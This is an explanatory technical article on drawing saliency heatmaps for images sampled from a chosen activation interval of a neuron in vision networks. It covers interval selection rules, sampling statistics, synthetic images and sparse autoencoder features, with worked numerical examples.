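# Saliency heatmaps for images in a chosen activation interval of a neuron

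## Neurons, activations and heatmaps

A saliency heatmap for a neuron, one unit in a neural network that processes images, is an image-sized grid of scores showing which regions of an image drive the neuron. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, use these heatmaps to find out what the neuron responds to. They usually draw them for the few images that activate it most. A broader method uses images from any chosen range of activation values, including ranges well below the maximum, because a neuron's behaviour at its peak may not show how it behaves at other activation levels.

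### The neuron and its activation map

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The sum is the pre-activation, and the function's output is the activation. In many vision networks the function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a layer of three neurons, without biases, that receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its pre-activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The third has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its pre-activation is about −3.02 and its activation is 0.

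Sorting images by their activation after ReLU loses information, because an image with a pre-activation of −0.01 and one with −3.02 both end up at zero, although the first came very close to activating the neuron. The pre-activation is also a plain sum, so each unit in the preceding layer contributes exactly its value times its weight. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses this property. The contributions of individual pixels can't be calculated as simply, because there are usually many more nonlinear functions between the pixels and the preceding layer.

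In a convolutional network, a neuron has a filter, which is a small grid of weights for each channel of the previous layer. The neuron applies the same filter at every position of its input and produces one number at each. These numbers form a grid called the neuron's activation map. Some researchers call the whole grid a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it, as Feucht and Bau note. The more common usage, which Oikarinen and Weng (2022) follow in *CLIP-Dissect*, treats the whole channel as one neuron, so a neuron has a grid of values for each image.

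A vision transformer arrives at a similar grid by another route. It cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. A stack of blocks then processes the tokens, and each block has two parts: attention, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which treats every token separately. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, write the first half of the feed-forward part as

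m_t = φ(W h_t + b),

where h_t is the vector of token t, W and b are learned weights and biases, and φ is the nonlinear function. Each coordinate of m_t is a neuron. In ViT-B16, a standard model with 12 blocks, a token has 768 coordinates outside the feed-forward part and 3,072 inside it, which makes 36,864 neurons in all. Collecting one coordinate from every patch gives that neuron's activation map. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives a map of 14 by 14 values.

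The choice of the feed-forward part is partly empirical. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) synthesised images that maximise various coordinates of a transformer. The images were noisy and uninterpretable for coordinates inside the attention part (its keys, queries and values), but recognisable for feed-forward neurons. They took the neurons' values after the nonlinear function, which in this model is GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU whose output can be slightly negative.

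The two architectures differ in the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence one value in the activation map. With 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a value in the first convolutional layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels and a value in the second on 5 by 5, and the field keeps growing with depth. In a transformer, attention can carry information between any two patches, so the receptive field is the whole image from the first block on. Even so, the values in a transformer's activation maps mostly still correspond to places in the image. Ghiasi and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 5 that seems to detect gravel. On a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, its map is high on nearly all the stony patches and low on the lizard. This correspondence breaks down in the last layer, where a neuron that responds to shopping carts has a roughly uniform map over the whole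 picture.

### One number per image

To sort or select images, a researcher has to reduce the grid to one number, the image-level activation. Oikarinen and Weng call the rule for doing this a summary function. They use the mean over all positions and note that any function that outputs a single number would work. The maximum is the obvious alternative. It favours small, intense matches, while the mean favours extended ones such as textures, so the choice between them can reverse a ranking. Suppose a map has 16 positions, and image A has the value 8 at one position and 0 at the others, while image B has the value 1 everywhere. A ranks higher by the maximum (8 to 1), but B ranks higher by the mean (1 to 0.5).

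In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) define image-level values as the maximum over patches, but they rank images by the average over patches to pick the ten that best represent a unit.

A third option is to read off the value at one position. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* does this for a million ImageNet photographs, 

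which it runs through the convolutional network InceptionV1. For each image this 2020 paper takes the activation at a random position, at least one step away from the border. Taking the centre every time would have skewed the sample towards whatever photographers tend to put in the middle of a picture. It is also possible to skip the image-level number altogether. Bağcı and colleagues rank pairs of an image and a position, so that one photograph can enter the list several times through different regions.

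### From the top images to an interval

The probe dataset is the set of images on which researchers record a neuron. They usually look only at its top-activating images, the few with the highest image-level activation. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes studying the top nine as common and warns that they may reflect only one of several kinds of feature that the neuron prefers. In 2026, Bağcı and colleagues still began with the strongest activations, and Chiaburu and colleagues with ten images.

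The survey's warning matters most for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Bağcı and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. If it responded slightly more to dogs than to the others, its top nine images could all be dogs. The standard explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so several features have to share one. Polysemanticity seems to persist in larger networks. Dravid and colleagues counted neurons whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models, and found that these recurring neurons become more selective as models grow. But the number of recurring neurons rises only as the total number of neurons to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many neurons has roughly three to five times as many recurring ones,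 so the less selective remainder makes up a growing share.

Even a neuron with a single theme may behave differently at different strengths. Oikarinen and Weng list among the limits of their own labelling method that some neurons may perform different functions at different activation ranges. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2019), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, made the range itself the object of study. If f(x) is the activation for image x, the inverse set consists of all natural-looking images with

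z1 ≤ f(x) ≤ z2,

where z1 and z2 are limits that the researcher picks. Part of their argument is that ordinary photographs seldom produce very high activations, so that an image at the maximum says little about what the neuron does with ordinary input. They generated synthetic images for the "volcano" output of CaffeNet, an older convolutional network. Volcanoes appeared at low activation as well as at high activation, and what changed was the amount of lava and smoke.

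They had two reasons for preferring synthetic images to photographs. A dataset may contain few images in the range or none, and a real photograph contains a lot of irrelevant material, which leaves the viewer unable to tell which part mattered. Heatmaps are an answer to the second complaint. With them, the procedure for real images has five steps:

1. Record the neuron's activation map, and from it the image-level activation, for every image in the probe dataset.
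2. Choose an activation interval from z1 to z2, whether by fixed values or by rank.
3. Sample images whose activation lies in the interval.
4. Draw a heatmap on each sampled image, either by altering the image and measuring the change in activation or by tracing the activation back through the network.
5. Interpret the images and heatmaps together, as a hypothesis about what the neuron responds to in that interval.

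Inspecting the top-activating images is the special case in which the interval sits at the very top of the scale.

### What the heatmap explains

Most of the literature on heatmaps is about explaining classifications. In the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, the network gives image x a score S_c(x) for class c, and the method assigns every pixel a relevance for that score. A heatmap for a neuron replaces S_c(x) with the neuron's activation f(x). Many methods allow this with little change, and *Saliency Maps* notes that the target of Grad-CAM, a popular method for class scores, could in theory lie in another layer. The target has to be a single number, so the activation map must again be reduced to its maximum, its mean or its value at one position. Heatmaps for the mean and for the highest position explain different quantities, even for the same neuron.

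A class score usually depends on many neurons, and its heatmap combines their evidence. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment on a scene classifier with a neuron that responds to snow. Ablating this neuron, which means setting its activation to zero, lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 percent. A heatmap for the "ski resort" score might reasonably mark lifts, skiers and snow, whereas a heatmap for the snow neuron should mark only what drives that neuron. The neuron's heatmap doesn't show whether the neuron matters to the classification, which is what the ablation measured. In the last layer, each class score is itself the output of a neuron, such as CaffeNet's volcano unit, so the class heatmap and the neuron heatmap are the same.

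"Saliency" also has an older meaning in computer vision. In that sense, a saliency map predicts where people will look first in a picture, and researchers check it against recordings of eye movements. A bright red sign in a grey street is salient in this sense, regardless of how a classifier uses it. But the sign may correctly appear dark in a neuron's heatmap if the neuron responds to pavement.

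### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

Much recent work replaces the network's own neurons with features that a second, smaller model learns from their activations. This model, a sparse autoencoder, takes an activation vector h from one layer and computes a longer vector

z = ReLU(W(h − b)),

from which it then reconstructs h. In the form that Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, give, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in z. The penalty pushes most entries of z to zero for any given patch. The hope is that each entry, called a feature, then stands for one thing where a neuron stood for several. The expansion can be large: Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, released autoencoders that turn 768 dimensions into 49,152 features.

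The five steps are essentially the same for features. A feature has a value at each patch, so it also has an activation map, an image-level activation and intervals, and it can be the target of a heatmap. Interpreting features still requires care. Joseph and colleagues found polysemantic features in some of their autoencoders. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several standard measures of feature quality with a score based on how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from a verbal description of it. The measures did not correlate with this score or with one another, so it remains unclear to what extent features are more interpretable than neurons.

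Sparse autoencoder features also provide a clear example of a misleading activation map. Han and colleagues studied features of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, including one they labelled "Despair". On one image, this feature's highest activation lay on a patch of background floor, but when they traced it back to the input, they found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. An activation map shows where a value is high, but attention in a transformer moves information between positions, so the cause may be somewhere else. They inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and judged about 14 percent to be displaced in this way at layer 22, the highest share of any layer, and very few in the early layers. They concede that such judgements are subjective, but evidently not every unit's map can be read as directly as the gravel neuron's.

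### Two toy neurons

Real neurons are too complicated for anyone to know in advance what a correct heatmap would look like. Two artificial ones, simple enough to check by hand, help to show what a given method measures. Let s1 and s2, each between 0 and 1, be the strength of some feature in two separate regions of an image, say an eye on the left and an eye on the right. The "both" neuron has the activation

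ReLU(s1 + s2 − 1),

and the "either" neuron has the activation

min(1, s1 + s2).

An ordinary network can compute the second formula too, since it equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s1 − s2). The ReLU has weights −1 and −1 and a bias of 1. *Saliency Maps* uses the same unit to illustrate saturation, where an input keeps rising but the output no longer changes.

| s1 | s2 | "Both" neuron | "Either" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
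| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At s1 = s2 = 1, the two neurons have activation 1, so any interval containing 1 selects this image for each of them. The "both" neuron reaches 1 only because the two regions are at full strength together, while one region would have been enough for the "either" neuron.

The rest of the sample would look different too. For the "both" neuron to have an activation between 0.9 and 1, s1 + s2 must be at least 1.9, so each region has a strength of at least 0.9 in every selected image. For the "either" neuron, the sum only has to be at least 0.9, so the selected images can have one strong region or two middling ones. If the two strengths varied independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the interval would select 0.5 percent of all images for the "both" neuron and 59.5 percent for the "either" neuron.

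## Activation intervals and how images are sampled from them

A short calculation gave the share of images in an interval for the two toy neurons, but nobody knows this share in advance for a neuron in a real network. The images a viewer sees for such a neuron depend on the dataset and the sampling method as much as on the limits z1 and z2.

### The set behind an interval

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán define a neuron's inverse set as the natural-looking images that give it an activation between z1 and z2 and have pixel values in the permitted range, such as 0 to 1.

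If we ignore naturalness, we can write the set down for a very simple model, a single neuron with activation σ(w·x + c). Here w·x is a weighted sum of the pixels, c is the bias, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Because σ is always increasing, the condition f(x) ≥ z1 becomes w·x + c ≥ σ⁻¹(z1), where σ⁻¹ is the inverse of σ. The images that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary, within the cube of all permitted pixel values. An upper limit below 1 adds a second, parallel boundary, which leaves a slice of the cube. In a deep network the boundaries are curved and have no such formula, so researchers can only explore the set through samples.

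A probe dataset D supplies some of these samples, namely

S(z1, z2) = {x in D : z1 ≤ f(x) < z2}.

The upper limit is exclusive here so that an image whose activation falls on the border between two neighbouring intervals belongs to only one. Unlike the inverse set, S reflects how common different kinds of image are in D. If D contains a thousand photographs of beaches and one of a lava flow, S may too, even though the inverse set contains any number of both.

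### Selecting images or selecting positions

An interval on the image-level activation selects whole images. The interval can also apply to single positions. If a_p(x) is the value of the activation map at position p, it selects all pairs (x, p) with z1 ≤ a_p(x) < z2, and each pair corresponds to a region of an image. Suppose a neuron has the following activation map on one photograph:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
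|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Row 2 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Row 3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Row 4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The photograph's image-level activation is 6.4 if we use the maximum over positions, which puts it in the interval from 6 to 7, and 1.87 if we use the mean, which puts it in the interval from 1 to 2. The activations at its individual positions fall into six intervals: seven are between 0 and 1, three between 1 and 2, three between 2 and 3, and one each in the intervals starting at 3, 4 and 6.

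In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) define a mask for each interval that keeps the individual positions whose activation lies inside it and sets the rest to zero. One photograph can therefore have a different mask for every interval, and each mask can be laid over the photograph as a simple heatmap.

The choice of level matters most for low intervals. If the image-level activation is the maximum, an interval from 0 to 1 contains only images on which the neuron is weak everywhere. The same interval applied to positions also includes weakly activated positions in images that activate the neuron strongly elsewhere, like the photograph above. A statement about what a neuron does "at low activation" is therefore ambiguous unless the level is given. The level also changes the number of values, since 50,000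 images with 14 by 14 maps supply 9.8 million position values. These provide far fewer independent observations, because neighbouring positions respond to overlapping parts of the same image.

### Where to set the limits

Suppose a researcher records a neuron on 50,000 images, and the image-level activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The share of images with activations above any value a is then e^(−a). About 31,600 images have activations between 0 and 1, but only about 78 have activations between 6 and 7. The top 15 images all have activations above roughly 8, because 50,000 × e^(−8.1) is about 15.

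The exponential distribution is a reasonable example, though real neurons vary. If activations are exponentially distributed, the highest activation among n images grows with the logarithm of n. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) reports nearly logarithmic growth for CaffeNet units, measured on random draws from more than 1.4 million ImageNet images.

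The table applies five common rules to the example, assuming that the highest activation is 11. The counts are expected values, rounded.

| Rule | Limits | Images per interval |
|---|---|---|
| Equal widths | 0, 2.2, 4.4, 6.6, 8.8, 11 | 44,500; 4,900; 550; 60; 8 |
| Quantiles (fifths) | 0, 0.22, 0.51, 0.92, 1.61, 11 | 10,000 each |
| Fractions of the maximum | at most 2.2; at least 8.8 | 44,500; 8 |
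| Standard deviations from the mean | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 11 | 31,600; 11,600; 4,300; 1,600; 900 |
| Five k-means clusters | 0, 0.60, 1.35, 2.37, 3.97, 11 | 22,600; 14,500; 8,200; 3,700; 950 |

Intervals of equal width make it easy to follow a neuron from weak to strong activation. *Visual DNA* (2023) summarises an image dataset by one histogram per neuron, with equal-width bins fixed in advance, and counts the values at all positions of all images. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues visualised points along directions that combine many neurons. They got the most informative pictures from points spaced evenly between the lowest and highest observed values. The drawback of equal widths is that some intervals can contain very few images. In the example, the last interval has eight images to draw from, while the first has 44,500.

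Quantiles guarantee enough images in every interval, but the intervals span very unequal ranges of activation. The top fifth in the example runs from 1.61 to 11, which is 85 percent of the range, and half of its images lie below 2.3. Finer quantiles near the top help. Oikarinen and Weng drew random images from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 percent for each neuron. In the example, these groups begin at 6.9, 4.6 and 3.0. The groups are nested, so a fifth of the images in the top 5 percent are also in the top 1 percent, and a sample from the wider group isn't limited to weaker activations. Quantiles also fail when many images share one value. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0 on 70 percent of the images, those images are tied and quantiles can't separate them.

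Activation intervals can be stated simply as fractions of a neuron's maximum activation. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) recorded the activations of 64 neurons on 1,370 images of scenes. For each neuron, they compared images at or above 80 percent of its maximum with those at or below 20 percent, cut-offs they call ad hoc, and ignored the images in between. For one neuron with a maximum of 10.90, the cut-offs were 8.72 and 2.18.

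The rule's weakness is that a single image, the one with the highest activation, determines all the limits. In the exponential example, the highest of 50,000 activations lies between 9.7 and 13.8 nine times out of ten, so the 80 percent limit lies between 7.8 and 11.0. On average, about 21 images exceed 7.8 and fewer than one exceeds 11.0. A larger dataset also tends to raise the limits, since the expected maximum rises by 2.3 with ten times as many images.

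Dalal and colleagues then tested the label "crosswalk" for their neuron on photographs newly collected from the web. Some of the published figures contradict each other. Of 47 crosswalk photographs set aside for a statistical test, 43 reportedly reached 8.72, yet their median activation is 4.13, so at least half of the 47 were at or below 4.13. The cut-off used in the test is unclear.

Limits set at a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean are easy to compute for any neuron, but how many images fall beyond them depends on the shape of the distribution. In the example, the standard deviation is 1, so three standard deviations above the mean is an activation of 4. About 900 images exceed it, whereas about 67 would if the distribution were bell-shaped. The rule doesn't work below the mean, because one standard deviation below it is already 0.

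The k-means algorithm searches for a given number of centres that keep the values close to their nearest centre, measured by squared distance. The limits between intervals lie halfway between neighbouring centres. La Rosa and colleagues apply it with five clusters to a neuron's non-zero position values. They prefer it to percentiles because a fixed split can divide the activations for one concept, such as a car, between two intervals. This argument is only partly convincing, because k-means uses only the activation values and has no information about which concept produced them. It also returns five clusters for an exponential distribution, which has no gaps or groups. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the clustering and suggest that a better algorithm could be developed.

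Equal-width intervals, with the same number of images drawn from each, seem the best default for comparing heatmaps at different activation strengths, because the viewer then knows what activation each group represents. Quantile intervals are suited to showing what the neuron does on typical images.

### Drawing images from the interval

Once the limits are fixed, the simplest method is to draw at random from all images in the interval. Another is to take the images closest to the midpoint, which keeps the activation nearly constant within the sample. In a narrow interval, the two methods give similar images. For example, between 6 and 7, a random draw has an average activation of 6.42, and the ten images nearest the midpoint lie between about 6.43 and 6.57.

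In a wide interval, choosing the images nearest the midpoint can produce a quite different sample from choosing at random. The midpoint of the top fifth is 6.3, and the ten nearest images have activations between about 6.25 and 6.36. In a random sample from the same interval, half the images would have activations between 1.61 and 2.3. Showing only the midpoint images under the label "top 20 percent" misrepresents that group.

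Near-duplicates are a problem for either method. Frames from one video, or two crops of one photograph, usually have similar activations, so they tend to fall into the same interval. Ten images made up of five such pairs contain little more information than five images. In an interval with 78 members, a single burst of photographs can make up a noticeable part of it. The remedy is to remove near-duplicates from the probe dataset first and, for position-level intervals, to take at most one position per photograph.

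Imbalance between classes is harder to deal with. By Oikarinen and Weng's count, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet include 118 dog breeds and 59 bird species. In a dataset with equal numbers per class, about 5.9 percent of the images would be birds. Suppose 20 percent of all bird images fall into some interval of a neuron, against 2 percent of all other images. The share of birds in the interval is then

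0.20 × 0.059 / (0.20 × 0.059 + 0.02 × 0.941) = 0.39.

If half the dataset were birds, the same calculation would give 0.91. The neuron and the limits are identical in both cases, but a viewer would probably call it a bird neuron only in the second.

Two of La Rosa and colleagues' scores measure these quantities separately. "Explanation coverage" is the share of images in the interval that match a label (the 39 percent), and "samples coverage" is the share of images with the label that fall into the interval (the 20 percent). Both scores count an image only if the labelled region overlaps with positions in the interval. Samples coverage doesn't change merely because birds are rarer in the dataset, so it is more comparable across datasets.

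The dataset can also lack the relevant content. CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, contains no birds, so when Oikarinen and Weng used it to probe the output neurons for two species of heron, they had to work with images of things like dolphins and dinosaurs. To measure how much the probe dataset matters, they had their method choose among the 1,000 class names for each output neuron of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. It chose the correct name for 95.0 percent of the neurons with ImageNet's validation images, 70.5 percent with Broden, a dataset of annotated scenes, objects and textures, and 46.2 percent with CIFAR-100.

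Even a subset of the right dataset can be too narrow. In *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, images from only 10 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories produced clearly lower maximum activations in the output layer of CaffeNet than the same number of images from all categories. Interval limits defined by the maximum would drop accordingly.

Some intervals contain no images. In the exponential example, the expected number of images between 11 and 12 is about 0.5, so this interval is empty about 59 percent of the time. An empty interval shows that such images are rare in this kind of dataset, but not that no image could produce the activation. By the usual rule of thumb, finding none among 50,000 means that their true share is probably below 3 in 50,000. The researcher can widen the interval, add more images, or use synthetic ones.

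Interval limits for one summary function don't apply to another either. For example, the photograph with a maximum of 6.4 has a mean of 1.87. Oikarinen and Weng switched from the mean to the maximum in one comparison, to match the procedure used for a set of human descriptions. Published intervals are comparable only if they use the same summary function.

### What a small sample supports

Suppose a researcher draws ten images at random from an activation interval, and all ten show birds. If the true share of birds in the interval is p, the probability of this result is p^10. The standard exact method for a 95 percent confidence interval rejects values of p that give this result a probability below 2.5 percent. Solving p^10 = 0.025 gives p = 0.69, so the confidence interval runs from 69 to 100 percent, and nearly a third of the images in the activation interval could show something else.

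The lower end rises slowly with the size of the sample. It is 48 percent for five out of five, 78 percent for 15 out of 15 and 93 percent for 50 out of 50. It takes 72 birds in a row to reach 95 percent. When the interval contains few images, the sample covers a substantial part of it, but this raises the lower end only slightly. For ten images out of the 78 between 6 and 7, the lower end is 72 percent instead of 69, so it is better to look at all 78.

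For polysemantic neurons, the main danger is that the sample misses a theme altogether. If 10 percent of the images in an interval show violins, a random sample of ten images has a 35 percent chance of including no violins. With 30 images, that chance drops to 4 percent.

These calculations don't apply to the top-activating images, because those images aren't a random sample. If the top 15 images in a dataset are all birds, we know the exact share of birds in the top 15, but we can't use it to estimate the share in the interval from 6 to 7.

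### Synthetic images inside an interval

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán give another reason for generating images besides empty intervals. A photograph may contain what drives the neuron without enough of it to reach the interval, so the images that do reach it need not resemble any photograph in the training data. Their method works as follows:

1. A generator network G turns a code, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image G(c). The program adjusts codes instead of pixels, because adjusting pixels directly tends to produce noise.
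2. It starts with ten random codes and pushes them towards the interval while also pushing the images apart. Formally, it looks for codes that maximise the sum over all pairs of ‖E(G(c_i)) − E(G(c_j))‖², subject to z1 ≤ f(G(c_i)) ≤ z2 for every image. E is an encoder, here the first layers of CaffeNet, which describes an image by 4,096 features. Distances between raw pixels would react too strongly to tiny changes.
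3. A penalty enforces the activation constraint. The program takes 100 optimisation steps, multiplies the weight of the penalty by ten and repeats. After about four rounds all ten images are in the interval, and it stops there without maximising the distances any further.
4. From these ten seeds it moves through the interval one step at a time. Every step pushes the new images away from each other and from the previous ones, while the penalty pushes back any image that strays outside. The program saves the images that are inside after each step. About 85 steps yield another 490 images, for a total of 500.

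Stopping early saves a lot of computation. Optimising 100 images together took around 13,000 steps, compared with about 400 for the seeds and fewer than 35 for the rest, and the results looked similar. The encoder was necessary because spreading out the codes themselves, instead of the encoded images, produced pictures with large white spots.

As printed, the constraint is z2 − f(G(c)) ≤ z2 − z1, which is equivalent to f(G(c)) ≥ z1. It is puzzling that this enforces the lower limit of the interval but not the upper one. Images that start from random codes presumably enter the interval from below, and the early stop would then keep them from overshooting, but anyone who repeats the method should check the final activations.

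They ran the program on six activation ranges for CaffeNet's volcano neuron, generated 500 images for each and published ten per range. Besides volcanoes with more or less lava and smoke, the samples included ash clouds and lava running through water with no volcano visible. An older method, which had no control over the activation, produced less varied images. The mean distance between encoded images was 5.58 for the new method and 4.82 for the old one. This comparison favours the new method because that method maximises nearly the same quantity that the comparison measures.

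The conclusion that more lava and smoke mean more activation comes from looking at the pictures. Nobody counted lava pixels or added lava to an image while holding everything else constant. Dey and colleagues, who interpreted similar series of synthetic images, warn that viewers are more likely to notice changes in an attribute they already have in mind. The volcano series is a good source of hypotheses, but confirming one would require intervening on the images.

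Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán also imposed intervals on two neurons at once, for example an activation between 40 and 50 for both "monastery" and "toilet seat". Few probe datasets would contain a photograph that meets both conditions, but the approach can sample images that do.

Synthetic images mainly lose information about how common each kind of scene is. The program spreads its images as widely as it can, so a scene that makes up one photograph in a million may appear as often as an everyday one. If 30 percent of the synthetic images show lava in water, that figure can't be used to estimate the share among real images with the same activation, and a confidence interval like the one for the birds would be meaningless.

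The images also depend on the networks that produce and compare them. The generator can only produce the kinds of images it has learned to produce, and whether they look natural depends entirely on its quality. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán point out that a better generator could replace theirs, which dates from 2017. The encoder consists of the early layers of CaffeNet, the same network that contains the volcano neuron. Two images that look different to a person but similar to CaffeNet therefore count as near-duplicates, and the program is unlikely to show both.

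Finally, a synthetic image may reach the interval because of a generator artefact that the viewer doesn't notice, whereas whatever activates the neuron in a real photograph at least occurs in the world. After a finding such as lava running through water, it is therefore best to search for real photographs of the same scene and check whether their activations also fall into the interval.

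## What neurons respond to below their highest activations

Sampling from a lower interval takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if it reveals something that the top-activating images don't. It might do so if weak activations account for a large part of the neuron's effect on the network's output, or if the images that produce them show different things from the top-activating images.

### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

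Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the effect by ablating one channel of ResNet-50 at a time and recording how the network's predictions changed on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For channel k and an image x with correct class y, they define the impact as

I_k(x, y) = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2.

ΔAcc is a score divided by the number of images that the intact network classifies correctly. The score is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the neuron, −1 if it does so only without the neuron, and 0 otherwise. ΔL is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it, divided by the total loss over all images. The loss increases as the network assigns the correct class a lower probability, so a positive impact means that the neuron helps.

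They then rank the images by the neuron's mean activation and compute the Top Impact,

TI_k(β) = (sum of |I_k| over the top fraction β of images) / (sum of |I_k| over all images).

If all images mattered equally, TI_k(β) would equal β. Averaged over all channels, the top 0.2 percent of images account for 1.5 percent of the total impact, and the top 10 percent account for 31 percent. The top 15 images, which the automatic labelling method MILAN relies on, account for 0.26 percent of the impact. The table splits the published averages into separate bands, and its last column divides each band's share of the impact by its share of the images.

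| Images, ranked by activation | Share of total impact | Impact per image (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.2% to 2% | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| 2% to 10% | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| 10% to 50% | 46.0% | 1.2 |
| Bottom half | 22.5% | 0.45 |

An image in the top 0.2 percent has about 17 times the impact of one in the bottom half, so Oikarinen and Weng's description of the impact as spread quite evenly over all inputs seems too strong, even though there are very few such top images. The spread also differs between layers. The top 10 percent of images account for 12 percent of the impact in the first convolutional layer, but 39 percent in layer 4, the last group of convolutional layers.

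These figures also do not show that neurons do anything different at low activation. Suppose activations follow the exponential distribution from the previous section, and the ablation effect is proportional to the activation. The top fraction β of images then accounts for β(1 + ln(1/β)) of the total effect. That is 1.4 percent for the top 0.2 percent of images, 33 percent for the top 10 percent and 85 percent for the top half. The measured values are 1.5, 31 and 77 percent. The close match may be partly luck, given how much the layers differ. Still, a neuron that detected a single thing, sometimes strongly and more often weakly, could produce similar numbers.

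Another problem is that the sums use absolute values, so small random effects add up. Suppose ablating a neuron has an effect of 1 unit on each of its top 100 images, and an effect of 0.1 units with a random sign on each of the other 49,900. The Top Impact of those 100 images is 100 / (100 + 4,990), or 2.0 percent, even though the neuron has no consistent effect on the other images. If we kept the signs, the random effects would mostly cancel, and their sum would typically be about 22 units, compared with 100 for the top images. But a signed total would make a neuron look unimportant if it reliably helps with some images and reliably harms others.

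### Neurons with different content at different levels

The better argument for studying lower intervals is the images in them. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations of individual ResNet-50 channels into eight intervals of equal width, from 0 to the maximum, and plotted the share of images from each class. Channel 140 responds mostly to birds throughout, but the kinds of bird change with the activation. Channel 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activation and to dog-like animals at lower activation. Labelling methods that use only the top images missed the dog-like animals.

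About 12 percent of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so the share of dogs in an interval has to be well above that to suggest that the neuron responds to dogs. Dogs also pull sleds and appear in snowy photographs, so the two themes may be less separate than they look. A heatmap could indicate whether the neuron responds to the dog or to the snow around it.

To describe such a neuron over its whole range, they propose a linear explanation, which predicts the activation as a weighted sum of concepts:

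s(x) = w1 · P(concept 1 | x) + w2 · P(concept 2 | x) + ...

Each P is the probability that the image contains the concept. It comes from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The method fits the weights on 70 percent of the images. A search then adds concepts one by one, up to ten, as long as each raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02. For channel 136, the explanation starts with snowmobile (weight 2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97).

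Oikarinen and Weng tested the explanations on images left out of the fitting, using a second SigLIP model to predict the activations from the explanation alone. In layer 4 of ResNet-50, the average correlation with the real activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for labels from their earlier method, CLIP-Dissect. This is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14 percent of the variance.

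In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones and measured the change in the loss. A score of 1 would mean the replacement made no difference, and 0 would mean it did no better than using the neuron's mean activation. The linear explanations scored 0.07 on average, and the older methods at most about 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the shortfall comes from neurons that have no simple description, though poor explanations or a weak simulator could also be responsible.

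CLIP-Dissect illustrates why labelling methods favour the top of the range. One version used cosine similarity to compare a neuron's activations with a concept over the entire probe dataset, and performed poorly. Oikarinen and Weng attribute this to the weight it gives to images that barely activate the neuron. The version they adopted depends mainly on the top 100 images. However, they discussed the limits of displaying only five top images and published a wider range of images for some neurons. The top images may well be the best place to find a short name for a neuron, but that name doesn't necessarily describe the rest of the range.

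Linear explanations can also miss differences between neurons, because they give a concept the same weight at every activation level. For the toy neurons from the first section, with s1 and s2 varying independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best linear fit is 0.5·s1 + 0.5·s2 − 1/3 for the "both" neuron and 0.5·s1 + 0.5·s2 + 1/3 for the "either" neuron. The fits differ only in the constant, which doesn't affect a correlation. Sampling by interval does distinguish the two neurons.

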